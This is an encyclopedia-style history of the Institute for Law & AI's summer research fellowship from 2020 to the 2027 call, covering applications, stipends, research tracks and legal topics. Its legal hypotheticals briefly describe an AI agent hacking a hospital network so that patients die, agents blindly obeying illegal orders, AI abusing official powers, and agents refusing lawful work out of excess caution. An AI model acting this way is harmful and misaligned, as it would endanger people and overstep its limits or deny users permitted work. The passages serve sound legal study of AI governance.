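# The Institute for Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship and Its Predecessor Programs

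## The Legal Priorities Project and its first summer programs, 2020 to 2022

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent think tank that studies the legal challenges of artificial intelligence. Its Summer Research Fellowship pays law students, lawyers and academics to do legal research under a mentor for about ten weeks. The fellowship has three tracks, which cover US law, EU law and new legal ideas outside current regulation. According to LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*, the fellows in each track also meet in person for a Convening Week.

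The program began in 2020, when LawAI was called the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). Its early fellows studied climate change and democratic representation as well as AI. LPP had a broader purpose than LawAI has now, and that purpose shaped whom it admitted and what it asked them to do.

### The founding of "legal priorities research"

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the fall of 2018. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to decide where their money or effort will do the most good. LPP introduced itself on the movement's online forum on August 30, 2020. Christoph Winter, a law professor at ITAM in Mexico with a Harvard affiliation, led it. The other founders were Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT, and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt, whom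 LawAI now lists as Jonas Freund. Their first donor was Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had given money in two rounds on the advice of a group named Effective Giving. By the time of the announcement, the founders had registered a nonprofit, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and organized a first summer fellowship.

Later accounts give other founding dates. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI's current description of itself, dates the institute's origins to 2019, and LPP elsewhere said that it began late that year. These dates are compatible if the idea came in 2018, organized work began in 2019 and the launch followed in 2020.

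The founders wanted to establish a new field, which they named legal priorities research. Scholars would work at two levels, first asking which problems lawyers ought to study and then doing the legal research on the problems they had picked. In an October 2021 interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021), Winter explained that the aim was to use law to work on the biggest problems in the world, rather than to look for the biggest problems within law. Winter added that scholars could set priorities using moral premises other than LPP's, provided they made those premises explicit.

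LPP's premise was longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, including the lives of future generations, is a key moral priority. Much of the case for it is that, if humanity survives, future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. Anyone who gives future lives some weight, and expects them to be worth living, therefore has reason to care a great deal whether those people come to exist. This leads directly to a concern with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as under an inescapable worldwide tyranny.

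*Existential Advocacy* (Bliss 2024) is the fullest outside account of how LPP applied these ideas. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, observed 59 online meetings at LPP over five months in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed 53 people there and at related organizations, including summer fellows. Bliss discloses a shift from observer to participant during the study, and LPP gave Bliss a one-year residency as a senior research fellow, so the account is not entirely an outside one.

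According to Bliss, the group compared causes by three criteria: importance (how many people a problem affects and how badly), neglect (how little attention it already gets), and tractability (whether anyone can do something about it at acceptable cost). In LPP's early period, engineered pandemics ranked high on all three. They could kill enormous numbers of people, governments were paying little attention, and lawsuits over unsafe laboratory practices seemed like a workable response. AI seemed just as important and neglected, but LPP's staff thought lawyers could do less about it, a judgment they later reversed.

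Such rankings depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. In *The Precipice* (2020), the standard work in the field, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. He put the risk at one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. Ord concedes the figures are highly speculative. William MacAskill, a fellow philosopher and leading longtermist, has suggested a total below one percent. Critics of longtermism object that it draws attention away from people who are suffering now. Longtermists answer that work to prevent extinction also guards against smaller disasters, which are more likely and would hurt people already alive.

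At launch, LPP named four causes: advanced AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions. When asked about nuclear war, the team said it was considering the subject but that nuclear security might be less neglected than the others. The research agenda that Winter, Schuett and colleagues published in 2021 dropped climate change from the focus areas, added "meta-research", and ended with space governance and animal law as candidates for further work.

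Winter gave an example in the interview of a legal question chosen on these grounds. If a man sets fire to a house without knowing that someone is inside, the law may punish him more severely for endangering that person, even if the person escapes unhurt. If the house was empty, he may still face punishment because he risked endangering somebody. Winter suggested that the same reasoning might apply to a developer who builds transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, without making sure that it will not go badly wrong. Under that reasoning, a court would not need to know exactly what the danger was or whom it threatened.

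A criminal lawyer might never think to ask this. The longtermist gets to it by starting from the size of the possible harm and then looking for relevant existing law. Winter complained that people debate new AI rules without first checking what existing law requires. The analogy leaves the hardest step open, because everyone knows that a burning house can kill the people inside, but a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that developing the AI system was comparably dangerous. An open question like this suits a summer project because it is narrow enough for one person to work on.

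### The fellowships of 2020 and 2021

The figures for the early programs come from an overview that the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) wrote partly to attract applicants. LPP accepted six of 72 applicants (8.3 percent) for the first fellowship, in 2020, and 15 of 148 (10.1 percent) in 2021. The 15 people accepted in 2021 came from ten countries on four continents.

Applications doubled between 2020 and 2021, with all of the growth coming from outside the law schools that LPP counted among the world's top 20. Applicants from those schools fell from about 45 (63 percent of the total) to about 36 (24 percent), while applicants from all other institutions rose from roughly 27 to roughly 112. One would expect this shift once a program spreads beyond its founders' own university circles.

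The programs were research stays of eight to ten weeks. LPP aimed them at graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in law, though students nearing the final year of a five-year undergraduate law degree could also apply. A more senior researcher supervised each fellow. LPP encouraged applicants to propose a research topic, and most fellows spent the summer on the topic they had proposed. In 2021, José Villalobos examined whether lawsuits could reduce existential risk, Marta Kartawik studied the economic regulation of AI, including what competition agencies might do, and Daniel Bertram studied legal frameworks for extreme climate change.

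Alongside their individual projects, the 2021 fellows ran weekly discussion groups on AI, biological risk, institutional design, space governance and meta-research. Staff and fellows gave sessions on research methods and software for research, and senior researchers took questions. An adviser from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work, held a workshop on career planning.

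LPP collected anonymous ratings immediately after each fellowship. The 2020 fellows rated their enjoyment 6.8 out of 7 and their willingness to recommend the program to an interested peer 7 out of 7, though at most six fellows responded. In 2021, LPP asked fellows whether they were glad they had taken part, and their answers averaged 4.5 out of 5. Because both the question and the scale changed, the ratings do not show whether satisfaction rose or fell.

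The 2021 scores for individual elements are more informative. On a scale where 2 meant very valuable and −1 meant harmful, a session on LPP's theory of change (how its research was supposed to lead to a safer future) and the talks at its Legal Priorities Lab tied for first at 1.67. One-to-one calls with LPP's researchers scored 1.63, the closing event 1.60 and one-to-one calls with other fellows 1.55. These differences are tiny for a group of 15. LPP published scores only for these five elements, so it is unknown how fellows rated the weekly groups or their supervision. In the written comments, several fellows praised the staff's helpfulness, one was surprised by the generosity of the stipend, and another would have liked more community building among the fellows.

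One fellow described the freedom to pursue their own research as a pleasant surprise, but LPP had already decided to drop this feature. For future editions, it planned to have fellows choose from a list of topics drawn up with partner organizations, so that decision-makers would be more likely to use the results. Both approaches are reasonable. A doctoral student who brings a topic has already done months of reading and may well get a publishable paper out of the summer, but even a good journal article can easily be about a question that officials don't need answered.

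The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) listed no fellowship for 2022 in either its overview or its review of that year. The review lists its field-building activities as a Summer Institute, a writing competition, an academic conference, a workshop at Oxford and some smaller efforts. Neither document gives a reason for the gap. A staff shortage is a plausible explanation, though LPP never offered it, because the equivalent of 1.1 full-time staff handled all of the field building and a new summer program took up much of the year.

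### The 2022 Summer Institute

That new program was the Legal Priorities Summer Institute, held in Oxford from September 3 to 8, 2022. LPP wanted to reach a larger audience with less previous exposure to its ideas. It chose an in-person format partly because a survey by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had pointed to the strong effect of such events on people's engagement. According to the announcement, the organizers aimed to bring law and policy students together, introduce them to legal priorities research, lead discussion of problems such as pandemics, runaway climate change and transformative AI, and prepare participants to work on those problems. Current law students, recent graduates and some public policy students could apply from anywhere in the world. Each participant received $2,500 plus travel, food and lodging, on condition that they attend everything and fill in an evaluation.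 For 35 people, the stipends alone come to $87,500, about 8 percent of LPP's total spending in 2022.

The days consisted of talks, debates, workshops and discussion groups. Cecil Abungu, a fellow from the 2020 cohort, spoke about research on longtermist AI governance from the perspective of the Global South. Researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk formed a panel on AI governance. Goodwin Gibbins of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute lectured on catastrophic climate change, and Laurens Prins of LPP described how one might design a litigation strategy against catastrophic biological risk. 80,000 Hours again ran a careers session.

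Fellows in 2020 and 2021 had a supervisor and two months or more to work on one question, while participants in the week in Oxford took up a new subject every few hours and left with contacts, reading and perhaps a changed career plan. One participant wrote that "having five days set aside just to think about these issues" was invaluable. LPP described the Institute as an introduction for younger people, typically law students, and the fellowship as a program for researchers who were already familiar with longtermism. At least one Institute participant later became a fellow at LPP. The Institute needed much less supervision per person, so LPP could consider expanding it to about 100 people while planning to shrink the fellowship to between five and ten.

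The event drew far more applications than either fellowship. LPP received 473 applications, 227 of them from undergraduates, and admitted 35 people from 18 countries, an acceptance rate of 7.4 percent. LPP noted that 113 applicants came from the world's top five law schools. Of those, 94 were from Oxford, where the event took place.

The figures on newcomers are harder to reconcile with the program's purpose. Of the applicants, 402 (85 percent) had little or no previous exposure to longtermism, compared with 14 of the participants (40 percent). LPP accepted almost 30 percent of the 71 applicants who already knew the ideas, more than eight times the rate for newcomers, which was about 3.5 percent. Its call for applications had welcomed people at all levels of familiarity and said it expected to accept many with limited experience. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because the same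 call promised places to people with "a high level of demonstrated interest," and someone who has already read about existential risk can demonstrate interest more easily. Still, the event was meant to bring in new people, and 60 percent of its participants already had some familiarity with longtermism.

Participants rated their likelihood of recommending the Institute to a colleague with similar interests at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They had to return an evaluation to receive their stipend, so few can have skipped it, which makes the score more trustworthy than that of a typical voluntary survey. But they answered right after a free week in Oxford, and a majority already knew something about the ideas presented, which may have raised the score. Four months later, LPP asked participants what good had come of the event and published a selection of the replies, including one from a participant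 who had turned down a job at a corporate law firm to look for policy work.

LPP acknowledged that money for the Institute became available only in late April, so staff had little more than four months to prepare an international event and worked to what they called "extremely tight deadlines." They extended the application deadline by a week, to June 24, but still planned to send decisions by July 1, which left seven days to finish choosing among 473 applicants. By then LPP had enough money to invite more participants, but the venue was too small and there were too few staff.

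The second fault LPP admitted was that it had lacked the capacity to follow up closely after the event with participants or with the other applicants, more than 400 of whom it had rejected. The call had offered follow-up reading groups, the chance to apply for career coaching, and help finding research and jobs. After September, LPP paused its remaining outreach and field-building work because it lacked staff.

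## The turn to AI, 2023 and 2024

By spring 2023, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) had decided to concentrate on AI. It also planned to spend more time on US law and to write more short reports, which could reach officials sooner than journal articles. LPP explained these decisions in its 2022 annual report, posted in May 2023, and they shaped the fellowships of the next two summers.

### Why LPP moved toward AI

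LPP's researchers now expected transformative AI much sooner than they had when they founded the organization. If it was only a few years away, a US company would probably build it, so US law would matter most. Research would also have less time to reach decision-makers. LPP thought it could finish reports faster than academic articles and tailor them better to those readers.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, followed within months by Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4, made officials and legal scholars take AI more seriously. LPP saw this as an opportunity, but feared that officials might recognize AI's power without worrying about whether it would do what its developers intended, and then adopt bad rules that would be hard to undo.

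Researchers had also begun to agree on ways of reducing the risk, such as safety tests for new models and controls on the computing power needed to train them. This probably helps explain why LPP dropped its early view that lawyers could do less about AI than about pandemics. Lawyers can do more with specific proposals than with a general worry about AI. For example, they can work out whether an agency has the power to require a safety test.

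Longtermism had meanwhile become harder to promote. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to longtermist causes. LPP reported that policymakers and legal scholars had since become less receptive to openly longtermist work. Some of the large effective altruist funders that LPP relied on had cut back. LPP also believed it had already made a good case for legal protection of future generations and expected further work on that subject to achieve less.

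The collapse of FTX changed how people received LPP's work, but not how dangerous AI was. LPP still wanted to reduce existential risk and planned to devote a larger share of its research to that goal. These reasons all favored the same decision, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. In its later account of its origins, LawAI mentions only its conviction that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of the time and the lack of rigorous legal research on AI.

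### The 2023 call

The 2023 program had a new name, the Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI. Fellows had previously brought their own topics, but the Legal Priorities Project now asked them to choose one from a list prepared by its staff and refine the question at the start of the summer. It would consider proposals about existential risks other than AI only in exceptional cases.

The call gave nine sample topics. Three were specifically about US law, and others dealt with lawsuits and product liability. One was how to design an international organization for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the physics laboratory CERN as possible models. Another was writing a syllabus for a course on law and transformative AI.

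The fellowship was open to the same groups of law students and researchers as before, from any country. Fellows would work remotely and full time for 8 to 12 weeks between July and October, though students could switch to part time once their classes resumed. Each fellow would lead one project with a mentor's support, attend regular meetings, occasionally present their work and comment on other people's drafts. The stipend was $10,000 regardless of the fellowship's length, so weekly pay ranged from about $833 for twelve weeks to $1,250 for eight.

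Applicants submitted a CV, optional writing samples and four answers of at most 750 characters (roughly 120 words) each. LPP asked applicants how well they knew the debate about existential risk from AI, why they wanted to research what law could do about it, which topics they preferred, and how the fellowship would help their careers. Those who passed this stage had one or two short online interviews.

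LPP did not require experience with AI, but an applicant with no interest in existential risk would have struggled with two of the four questions on the application form. LPP could therefore use the form to find the fellows it wanted, who already knew about longtermism.

### The law behind three of the topics

Three of the topics show that LPP wanted its fellows to take an established legal rule and work out what would happen if someone applied it to AI.

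**Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.** A person who sues over an injury normally has to prove negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The law drops this requirement for a few very dangerous activities. A company that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for a house it damages even if it took every sensible precaution. US courts generally reserve this rule for activities that few people engage in and that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care.

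Suppose a developer tests a new AI agent as carefully as anyone in the industry and then releases it. The agent breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment, and patients die. In a negligence case, the families might well lose, because the developer could show that it had been careful. Under strict liability, the developer's care would be no defense. The families would have to persuade the court that developing the agent was abnormally dangerous and that the agent caused the deaths.

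The outcome could depend on whether the court describes the activity as using AI, which is common, or as training the most powerful models, which only a handful of companies do. The developer would also argue that better testing would have prevented the accident, so ordinary negligence law was enough. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 1990, in a case about a toxic chemical that leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. The families could answer that nobody yet knows how to make such an agent reliably safe, and quote AI companies' own warnings as evidence.

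Even if the families won, a company still couldn't pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe nobody would be left to sue. Strict liability could therefore reduce existential risk only by making developers more careful in advance, for instance because they fear smaller accidents or because their insurers demand precautions.

A US agency has only the powers that Congress has given it. When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, the major questions doctrine requires it to point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on this doctrine to rule that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use an air pollution law to shift the country's electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources.

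Suppose the Federal Trade Commission forbids companies to train very large AI models without a license. The commission may act against "unfair" business practices, but Congress gave it that power in 1938. A court would probably conclude that if Congress had wanted the commission to license a whole industry, it would have said so. The commission would have a much stronger legal case for punishing a company that lied to customers about its safety tests, since policing deception is part of its ordinary work.

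A summer fellow could usefully study how much an agency could do without a new statute. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a LawAI memorandum, concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing the most advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation, but that agencies might achieve some of its goals with their existing powers.

Agencies lost another advantage in June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* had suggested that the change might harm AI governance more than other kinds of regulation, though opponents of AI regulation would see that as a benefit.

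The US Constitution's First Amendment protects freedom of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, a test that few laws pass.

In 2024, California banned certain deceptive AI-generated content about elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, sued the state. That October, a federal judge blocked most of the law while the case continued, finding that it probably restricted too much protected speech, including satire.

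It is harder to predict how a court would treat a rule aimed at catastrophic risk. Suppose a law forbade companies to publish a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer could cite a federal appeals court's 2000 ruling that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. The government could reply that programmers read source code to learn ideas from one another, while nobody reads billions of weights that way, and that the law targets what the model can do rather than any opinion it expresses. If the court agreed, it would apply a more lenient test, so a legislature expecting this challenge could write its law around dangerous capabilities instead of forbidden content.

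### The July deadline and the grant

The deadline for the 2023 fellowship was July 6. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had shown the call to a friend in law school, who pointed out that students at good schools settle their summer plans well before late June, so most could not commit to 8 to 12 weeks of full-time work. The commenter feared that LPP was shrinking its applicant pool and perhaps lowering its quality. LPP had advertised its writing competition just as late the year before.

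The Legal Priorities Project agreed with the criticism but defended its decision to go ahead. Its funder had promised to pay only if LPP found suitable applicants, so a failed search would have wasted little more than the time spent on advertising. The fellowship was also open to people outside US law schools, and only 122 of the 864 applications came from the US. LPP also expected that a successful summer would help it secure funding earlier in future years.

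That was almost six times as many applications as in 2021, so LPP had enough people to choose from. The complaint about US students, who were the most likely to have made other plans, is harder to dismiss. Only 14 percent of the applications came from the US in the year LPP decided to concentrate on US law, though nobody knows how many more Americans would have applied in February.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $75,000 for the fellowship, enough for seven stipends of $10,000, which fits LPP's plan to take between five and ten fellows. The commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy had set the condition, but LPP didn't confirm this. If LPP kept to its plan, it took about 1 percent of applicants, a far smaller share than in 2021.

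### A new name and the 2024 call

LPP most likely became LawAI between November 2023 and February 2024. *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*, a forum post about reports that LPP completed as late as November 2023, still uses the old name. The call for the 2024 fellowship, which The Nonlinear Library's *LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship* (2024) dates to February 8, 2024, uses the new one. One of the reports, *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023), now has the new name on its cover, but LawAI may have added it later, because the report still links to LPP's old website.

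The terms of the 2024 fellowship were much the same. LawAI again offered $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of remote work, this time between June and October, and invited law students and postdoctoral researchers to apply. Fellows might also help with other projects and would get career advice. They had somewhat more freedom than in 2023, because they would choose a question with their supervisor and because LawAI welcomed other topics if they concerned the risks of transformative AI.

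The suggested topics again included liability, agency powers and the First Amendment. LawAI added a question about EU law, including the AI Act, which came into force that August. Other new questions were more practical, such as how a government might require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, or how an insurance market for AI might develop. Throughout the announcement, LawAI referred to risks from transformative AI and never used the word "existential," which had appeared in the first paragraph of the 2023 call. One would expect this change from an organization that had noticed a cooler reception for longtermism, though LawAI did not explain its wording.

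LawAI moved the deadline to February 16, almost five months earlier than in 2023. This gave US students a much better chance of fitting the fellowship into their summer, although large law firms usually recruit second-year students even earlier. But applications fell by about a quarter, to 638, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The forum announcement came eight days before the deadline, which may have kept some people from applying. LawAI did not say how many of the 638 were from the US, so it is unclear whether the earlier date attracted more of the students LPP had missed.

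No available source gives the number of fellows in 2023 or 2024. The Org, a website of company staff charts, lists Kevin Frazier, a law professor at St. Thomas University, as an LPP summer research fellow, apparently in 2023. This is some evidence that the fellowship ran that year.

It is also unclear whether a Summer Institute ran in either year. LPP had hoped to hold one for about 35 people in 2023 and a larger one in 2024 if it could hire more staff. LawAI later described the Summer Institute on Law and AI as one of three events it "launched" in 2025, which suggests there had been none since the week in Oxford. But LawAI may have meant only that the event was new under that name.

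## Three tracks and a year-round program, 2025 to the 2027 call

In 2025, LawAI divided its Summer Research Fellowship into its three current tracks, one for each of its research teams: US law, EU law and Legal Frontiers, the track for new legal ideas. Applications rose from 638 in 2024 to 4,971 for the summer of 2025, according to LawAI's annual report. The report also gives a 2025 total of 6,089, which probably includes applications to the first winter fellowship, due that October. Both 2025 figures count applications, so anyone who applied to two tracks may be counted twice.

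### What each track studies

The US team studies what existing law allows regulators to do and what new powers they would need. It also asks how courts and insurers would handle harm from AI if legislators did nothing. Both subjects were on the 2023 list of topics.

Another subject is compute, the specialized hardware needed to train and run advanced models. Compute is easier for regulators to detect, measure and cut off than data or algorithms, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A law might therefore apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. A fellow could work out how to write that threshold so that a developer can't avoid it by, for instance, splitting one training run among several companies.

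The case for such thresholds has weakened. In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI* (2025), LawAI researchers O'Keefe, Maas and Tay noted that developers depend less on centralized compute than before, because they can spread training over many sites and because reasoning models gain ability by computing longer on each answer. They seriously doubted that governments could rely on compute in the long run to decide which models need approval. They suggested studying licensing for driving, hunting and practicing law, because most people get the required license even though the government can't easily stop those who don't.

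The EU-law track centers on the AI Act. LawAI's team works mainly on the rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and on how the European Commission enforces them. Companies that put these models on the EU market must generally document them. If a model poses a "systemic risk," the company must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, though the company can argue that its model is an exception.

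Suppose a startup takes a powerful model that another company has released and trains it further, until it can help people break into computer networks. The Act doesn't make it obvious who should answer for the new danger. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating the startup as the provider of the modified model if the extra training used more than a third of the original training compute. A developer can make a model far more dangerous with much less than that. A fellow could examine whether the text of the Act supports the one-third figure, whether the original company's duties cover misuse it could have foreseen, and what the EU's courts might decide, since the guidelines don't bind them.

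Such work can feed into the *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, a reference work that LawAI began publishing with the University of Cambridge in early 2026. The team also studies how national approaches, currently mainly Germany's, fit with the EU's rules, and it examines the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Christoph Winter, LawAI's director, advised the Commission's AI Office on its safety chapter, so a fellow who criticized that chapter would be criticizing a text he helped shape.

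The subjects of the Legal Frontiers track have changed the most. In 2025, fellows on this track could choose either AI agents and the rule of law or international institutions for regulating AI. For 2027, the main subjects are law-following AI and automated governance, and LawAI also invites researchers who use methods from economics, history or empirical social science.

### Law-following AI and automated governance

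An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for someone, such as booking travel or negotiating a purchase, without asking for approval at every step. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. For example, it would decline a sales manager's order to bribe an official, and if told only to win the contract, it would not break into a competitor's email to do so. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also uses the term for a policy proposal that the law should require this design for agents in certain settings.

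When a machine causes harm, lawyers usually ask which person or company should pay, and the US team does the same with AI agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors went further and proposed that the law place duties directly on the agents. They compared this to the invention of corporate personhood, which gave legal duties to companies, and argued that the most advanced models could already read and reason about laws well enough to make the idea practical.

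Winter, another co-author, defended the proposal before a committee of the European Parliament in July 2025. Winter argued that laws come from a democratic process, whereas a company chooses an AI system's values by itself. When a legislature changes the law, law-following agents can adjust their behavior. Winter also warned that agents without legal limits might blindly follow orders.

A difficult part of the proposal is deciding which laws an agent should follow and how strictly. Police rarely stop a driver for going slightly over the speed limit, and people rely on that leniency. Millions of agents that never broke a rule would apply outdated and badly drafted laws to the letter, and LawAI lists this "perfect enforcement" among the risks discussed at the workshop. In a dictatorship, an agent that obeyed every law might have to report its own user for criticizing the government. Supporters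 can answer that agents should follow only some laws, but then somebody has to choose which ones, which weakens the democratic argument.

An agent would also have to act when the law is unclear. Lawyers often disagree about whether a business plan is legal, and the agent would have to guess how a court would rule. An agent that refused at a 10 percent chance of illegality would be useless for much ordinary work, while one that refused only at 90 percent would regularly break the law. A summer fellow could take one area, such as competition law, and try to work out where the threshold should be.

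Automated governance means using AI to do the work of governing and of complying with rules. A regulator whose staff could read only a sample of companies' safety reports might have an AI system read all of them. A company might use AI to check its own conduct every day. If this made compliance much cheaper, legislators might accept stricter rules.

O'Keefe and colleagues considered what would happen if AI systems took over more of the work of lawyers, including drafting laws, investigating violations and deciding cases. Such systems could spot a loophole and draft an amendment before many people had exploited it. They could also give ordinary citizens cheap help against an abusive lawsuit or an oppressive official. But if everyone could sue at almost no cost, the courts might slow down or take technological shortcuts. An AI system with official powers might also abuse them, which is one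 reason to want it to follow the law. The three researchers thought that humans should probably keep certain jobs, such as judge on a country's highest court, and left the rest of the list to others.

### From remote work to ten weeks in person

In 2025, the fellowship still lasted 8 to 12 weeks and was remote by default on all three tracks, though fellows could now choose among several start dates. LawAI paid US fellows $1,500 a week and brought them to Washington for a week in July. On the EU-law track, LawAI paid €1,200 a week and planned an in-person week in August. Legal Frontiers fellows received $1,500 a week and met at a two-day workshop in Cambridge, England.

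LawAI fixed the length at ten weeks in 2026. It also moved the EU-law track to its Cambridge office, offering €2,000 a week there and less for remote work. The US track remained remote by default, with one week together in Washington or Berkeley, according to Opportunities Corners' *LawAI Summer Fellowship 2026 in USA (Fully Funded)*. The US weekly rate was still $1,500, as Opportunity Desk (2025) reported. Applications were due on January 30, but LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* (2026), an advertisement on a British academic jobs site, listed the deadline as February 7.

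For 2027, LawAI expects US fellows to spend the summer in Washington as well. Only Legal Frontiers is still remote by default.

| 2027 terms | US | EU law | Legal Frontiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 14 to August 20 | June 28 to September 3 | June 14 to August 20 |
| Place | Washington | Cambridge, UK | Remote, with the option of Washington or Cambridge |
| Convening Week | June 21–25, Washington | July 5–9, Cambridge | June 21–25, Washington |
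| Weekly stipend | $2,000 | £1,000 | $1,800 in the US, £1,000 in the EU or UK |
| Relocation payment | $10,000 | £7,000 | Possible extra money for working in person |
| Legal background | US legal study or comparable professional experience | Any background in law; EU law desirable | Usually strong, with exceptions for other fields |
| Deadline | January 29, 2027 | January 29, 2027 | January 29, 2027 |

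A US fellow who moves to Washington will receive $30,000 over the ten weeks: $20,000 in weekly payments and $10,000 for relocation. That is three times the $10,000 that fellows received in 2023, although the 2023 fellows could stay at home. A fellow who already lives in Washington will receive $20,000, twice the 2023 amount. Large US law firms pay their summer associates more than $4,000 a week, so students who could work at one still give up a good deal of money by choosing the fellowship.

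An EU-law fellow who moves to Cambridge for the full ten weeks will receive £17,000 (£10,000 in weekly payments and £7,000 for relocation). At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $22,000, a little more than twice the 2023 stipend. Ten weeks in Cambridge paid slightly more in 2026, at €20,000, or £17,400 at 87 pence to the euro. LawAI has mostly moved money from the weekly rate into the relocation payment, so a fellow who already lives in Cambridge will now get only £10,000.

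LawAI says it moved to in-person work so that fellows can meet its staff, as well as policy specialists in Washington or visitors to the Cambridge office. This is plausible, since a fellow who wants a job in AI policy probably gains more from ten weeks near the people who hire than from a single week of meetings. But the change makes the program harder to join for people who have young children, can't leave a job or may have trouble getting a visa. LawAI will consider remote arrangements case by case, but on the US track it treats a law student's ability to come to Washington as a factor in selection. On the EU-law track, it will pay the British visa fee and health surcharge, and will arrange remote work if the government refuses the visa.

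### Who can apply and how LawAI chooses

LawAI has become stricter about legal background for the US track. In 2025, it welcomed applicants from any country who wanted to apply their skills to US law. For 2027, it wants applicants to have a strong understanding of the US law relevant to AI regulation, gained through formal study in the US or comparable professional experience. Its example of someone with formal study is an incoming first-year law student, which is odd because such a student may not yet have attended a class.

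The EU-law track, by contrast, has relaxed its requirements. The 2026 call required a strong understanding of the EU law that applies to AI, but for 2027 any background in law is enough, and exceptional undergraduates in their final year may apply. Legal Frontiers also considers people from fields such as computer science, economics and philosophy if they can explain how their research would help shape law and policy. Anyone who wants to do technical research must find their own qualified technical supervisor. No track requires previous research on AI.

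Candidates begin with an online form that takes 20 to 30 minutes. They can apply to several tracks, using a separate form for each. LawAI considers EU-law applications as they arrive, so it makes sense to apply early. It doesn't give individual feedback.

The next step is an asynchronous interview, in which candidates record answers to set questions. It lasts about 20 minutes for the US and Legal Frontiers tracks and 30 minutes for EU law. In early 2025, this step was an exploratory interview of about 30 minutes. LawAI introduced the asynchronous version with the first winter fellowship. It gave no reason, but the volume of applications was probably part of it. Half-hour conversations with only a tenth of the summer 2025 applicants would have taken about 250 hours.

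LawAI uses this interview to learn what candidates think about the development of AI and its consequences for society, law and policy. In 2023, it asked about existential risk by name. The newer wording is more neutral, but LawAI doesn't explain how it judges the answers, so a candidate who doubts that AI will transform society can't know whether saying so would hurt their application.

Candidates who get through then talk to a member of the research staff for 30 to 45 minutes, depending on the track. They discuss their interests, goals and whether the program suits them, and can ask questions. LawAI aims to tell US applicants its decision by mid-March and everyone else by the end of March. It also pays $1,000 to eligible people who refer a successful candidate, which may help it find good applicants but favors those who already know someone in the field.

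The EU-law call adds that LawAI may use AI tools to help review applications at any stage, while a member of its team makes every decision. How much influence the tools have on those decisions depends on what they do. A reviewer can easily check a software summary of a CV, but if software ranks several thousand applications and staff read only the top few hundred, the ranking settles most outcomes in advance, even though a person still makes each decision. LawAI doesn't say which is closer to its practice. The EU's AI Act classes software for filtering job applications as high-risk, though it is unclear whether that would cover a fellowship based in England.

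### Projects and mentors

Each fellow agrees on a project with a mentor at LawAI. This arrangement falls between those of 2020 and 2021, when most fellows worked on topics they had proposed, and 2023, when they chose from a list. US fellows agree on the topic with their mentor and have considerable freedom over the format, such as a law review article or a short policy brief. Fellows on the EU-law track can join an existing project or develop a new one, but the team's priorities and the fellow's expertise help determine both topic and format. Legal Frontiers asks applicants who strongly prefer one type of project to say so in their application, so that staff can judge whether they could support it.

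Some fellows spend the summer on one piece of writing, while others do research for several of LawAI's own projects. A single article gives a fellow something to show future employers. Fellows who help with several projects see more of how policy advice works but may finish with little work under their own name. Fellows have meetings and presentations, as in 2023, along with question-and-answer sessions with outside experts, and some may get to advise governments or companies. EU-law fellows may be able to stay for up to five more weeks.

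LawAI promises mentoring from its research staff and affiliates but doesn't name the mentors in its calls. Its staff profiles, including *Mackenzie Arnold*, *Cullen O'Keefe* and *Thomas Lilamand*, suggest whom a fellow might work with. Arnold, who runs the US team, specializes in administrative law and liability and once clerked for a federal appeals judge. O'Keefe leads Legal Frontiers, where Janna Tay, a former technology lawyer, is a research manager. The EU-law staff has included Lilamand, a European Commission official on leave who spent more than four years in the Commission's legal service.

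The EU-law track's leadership is less clear. The 2025 annual report names Emily Gillett, a former barrister with 15 years of courtroom experience, as interim director. LawAI's undated *Team* page lists Gillett as a senior research scholar and shows no director for EU law.

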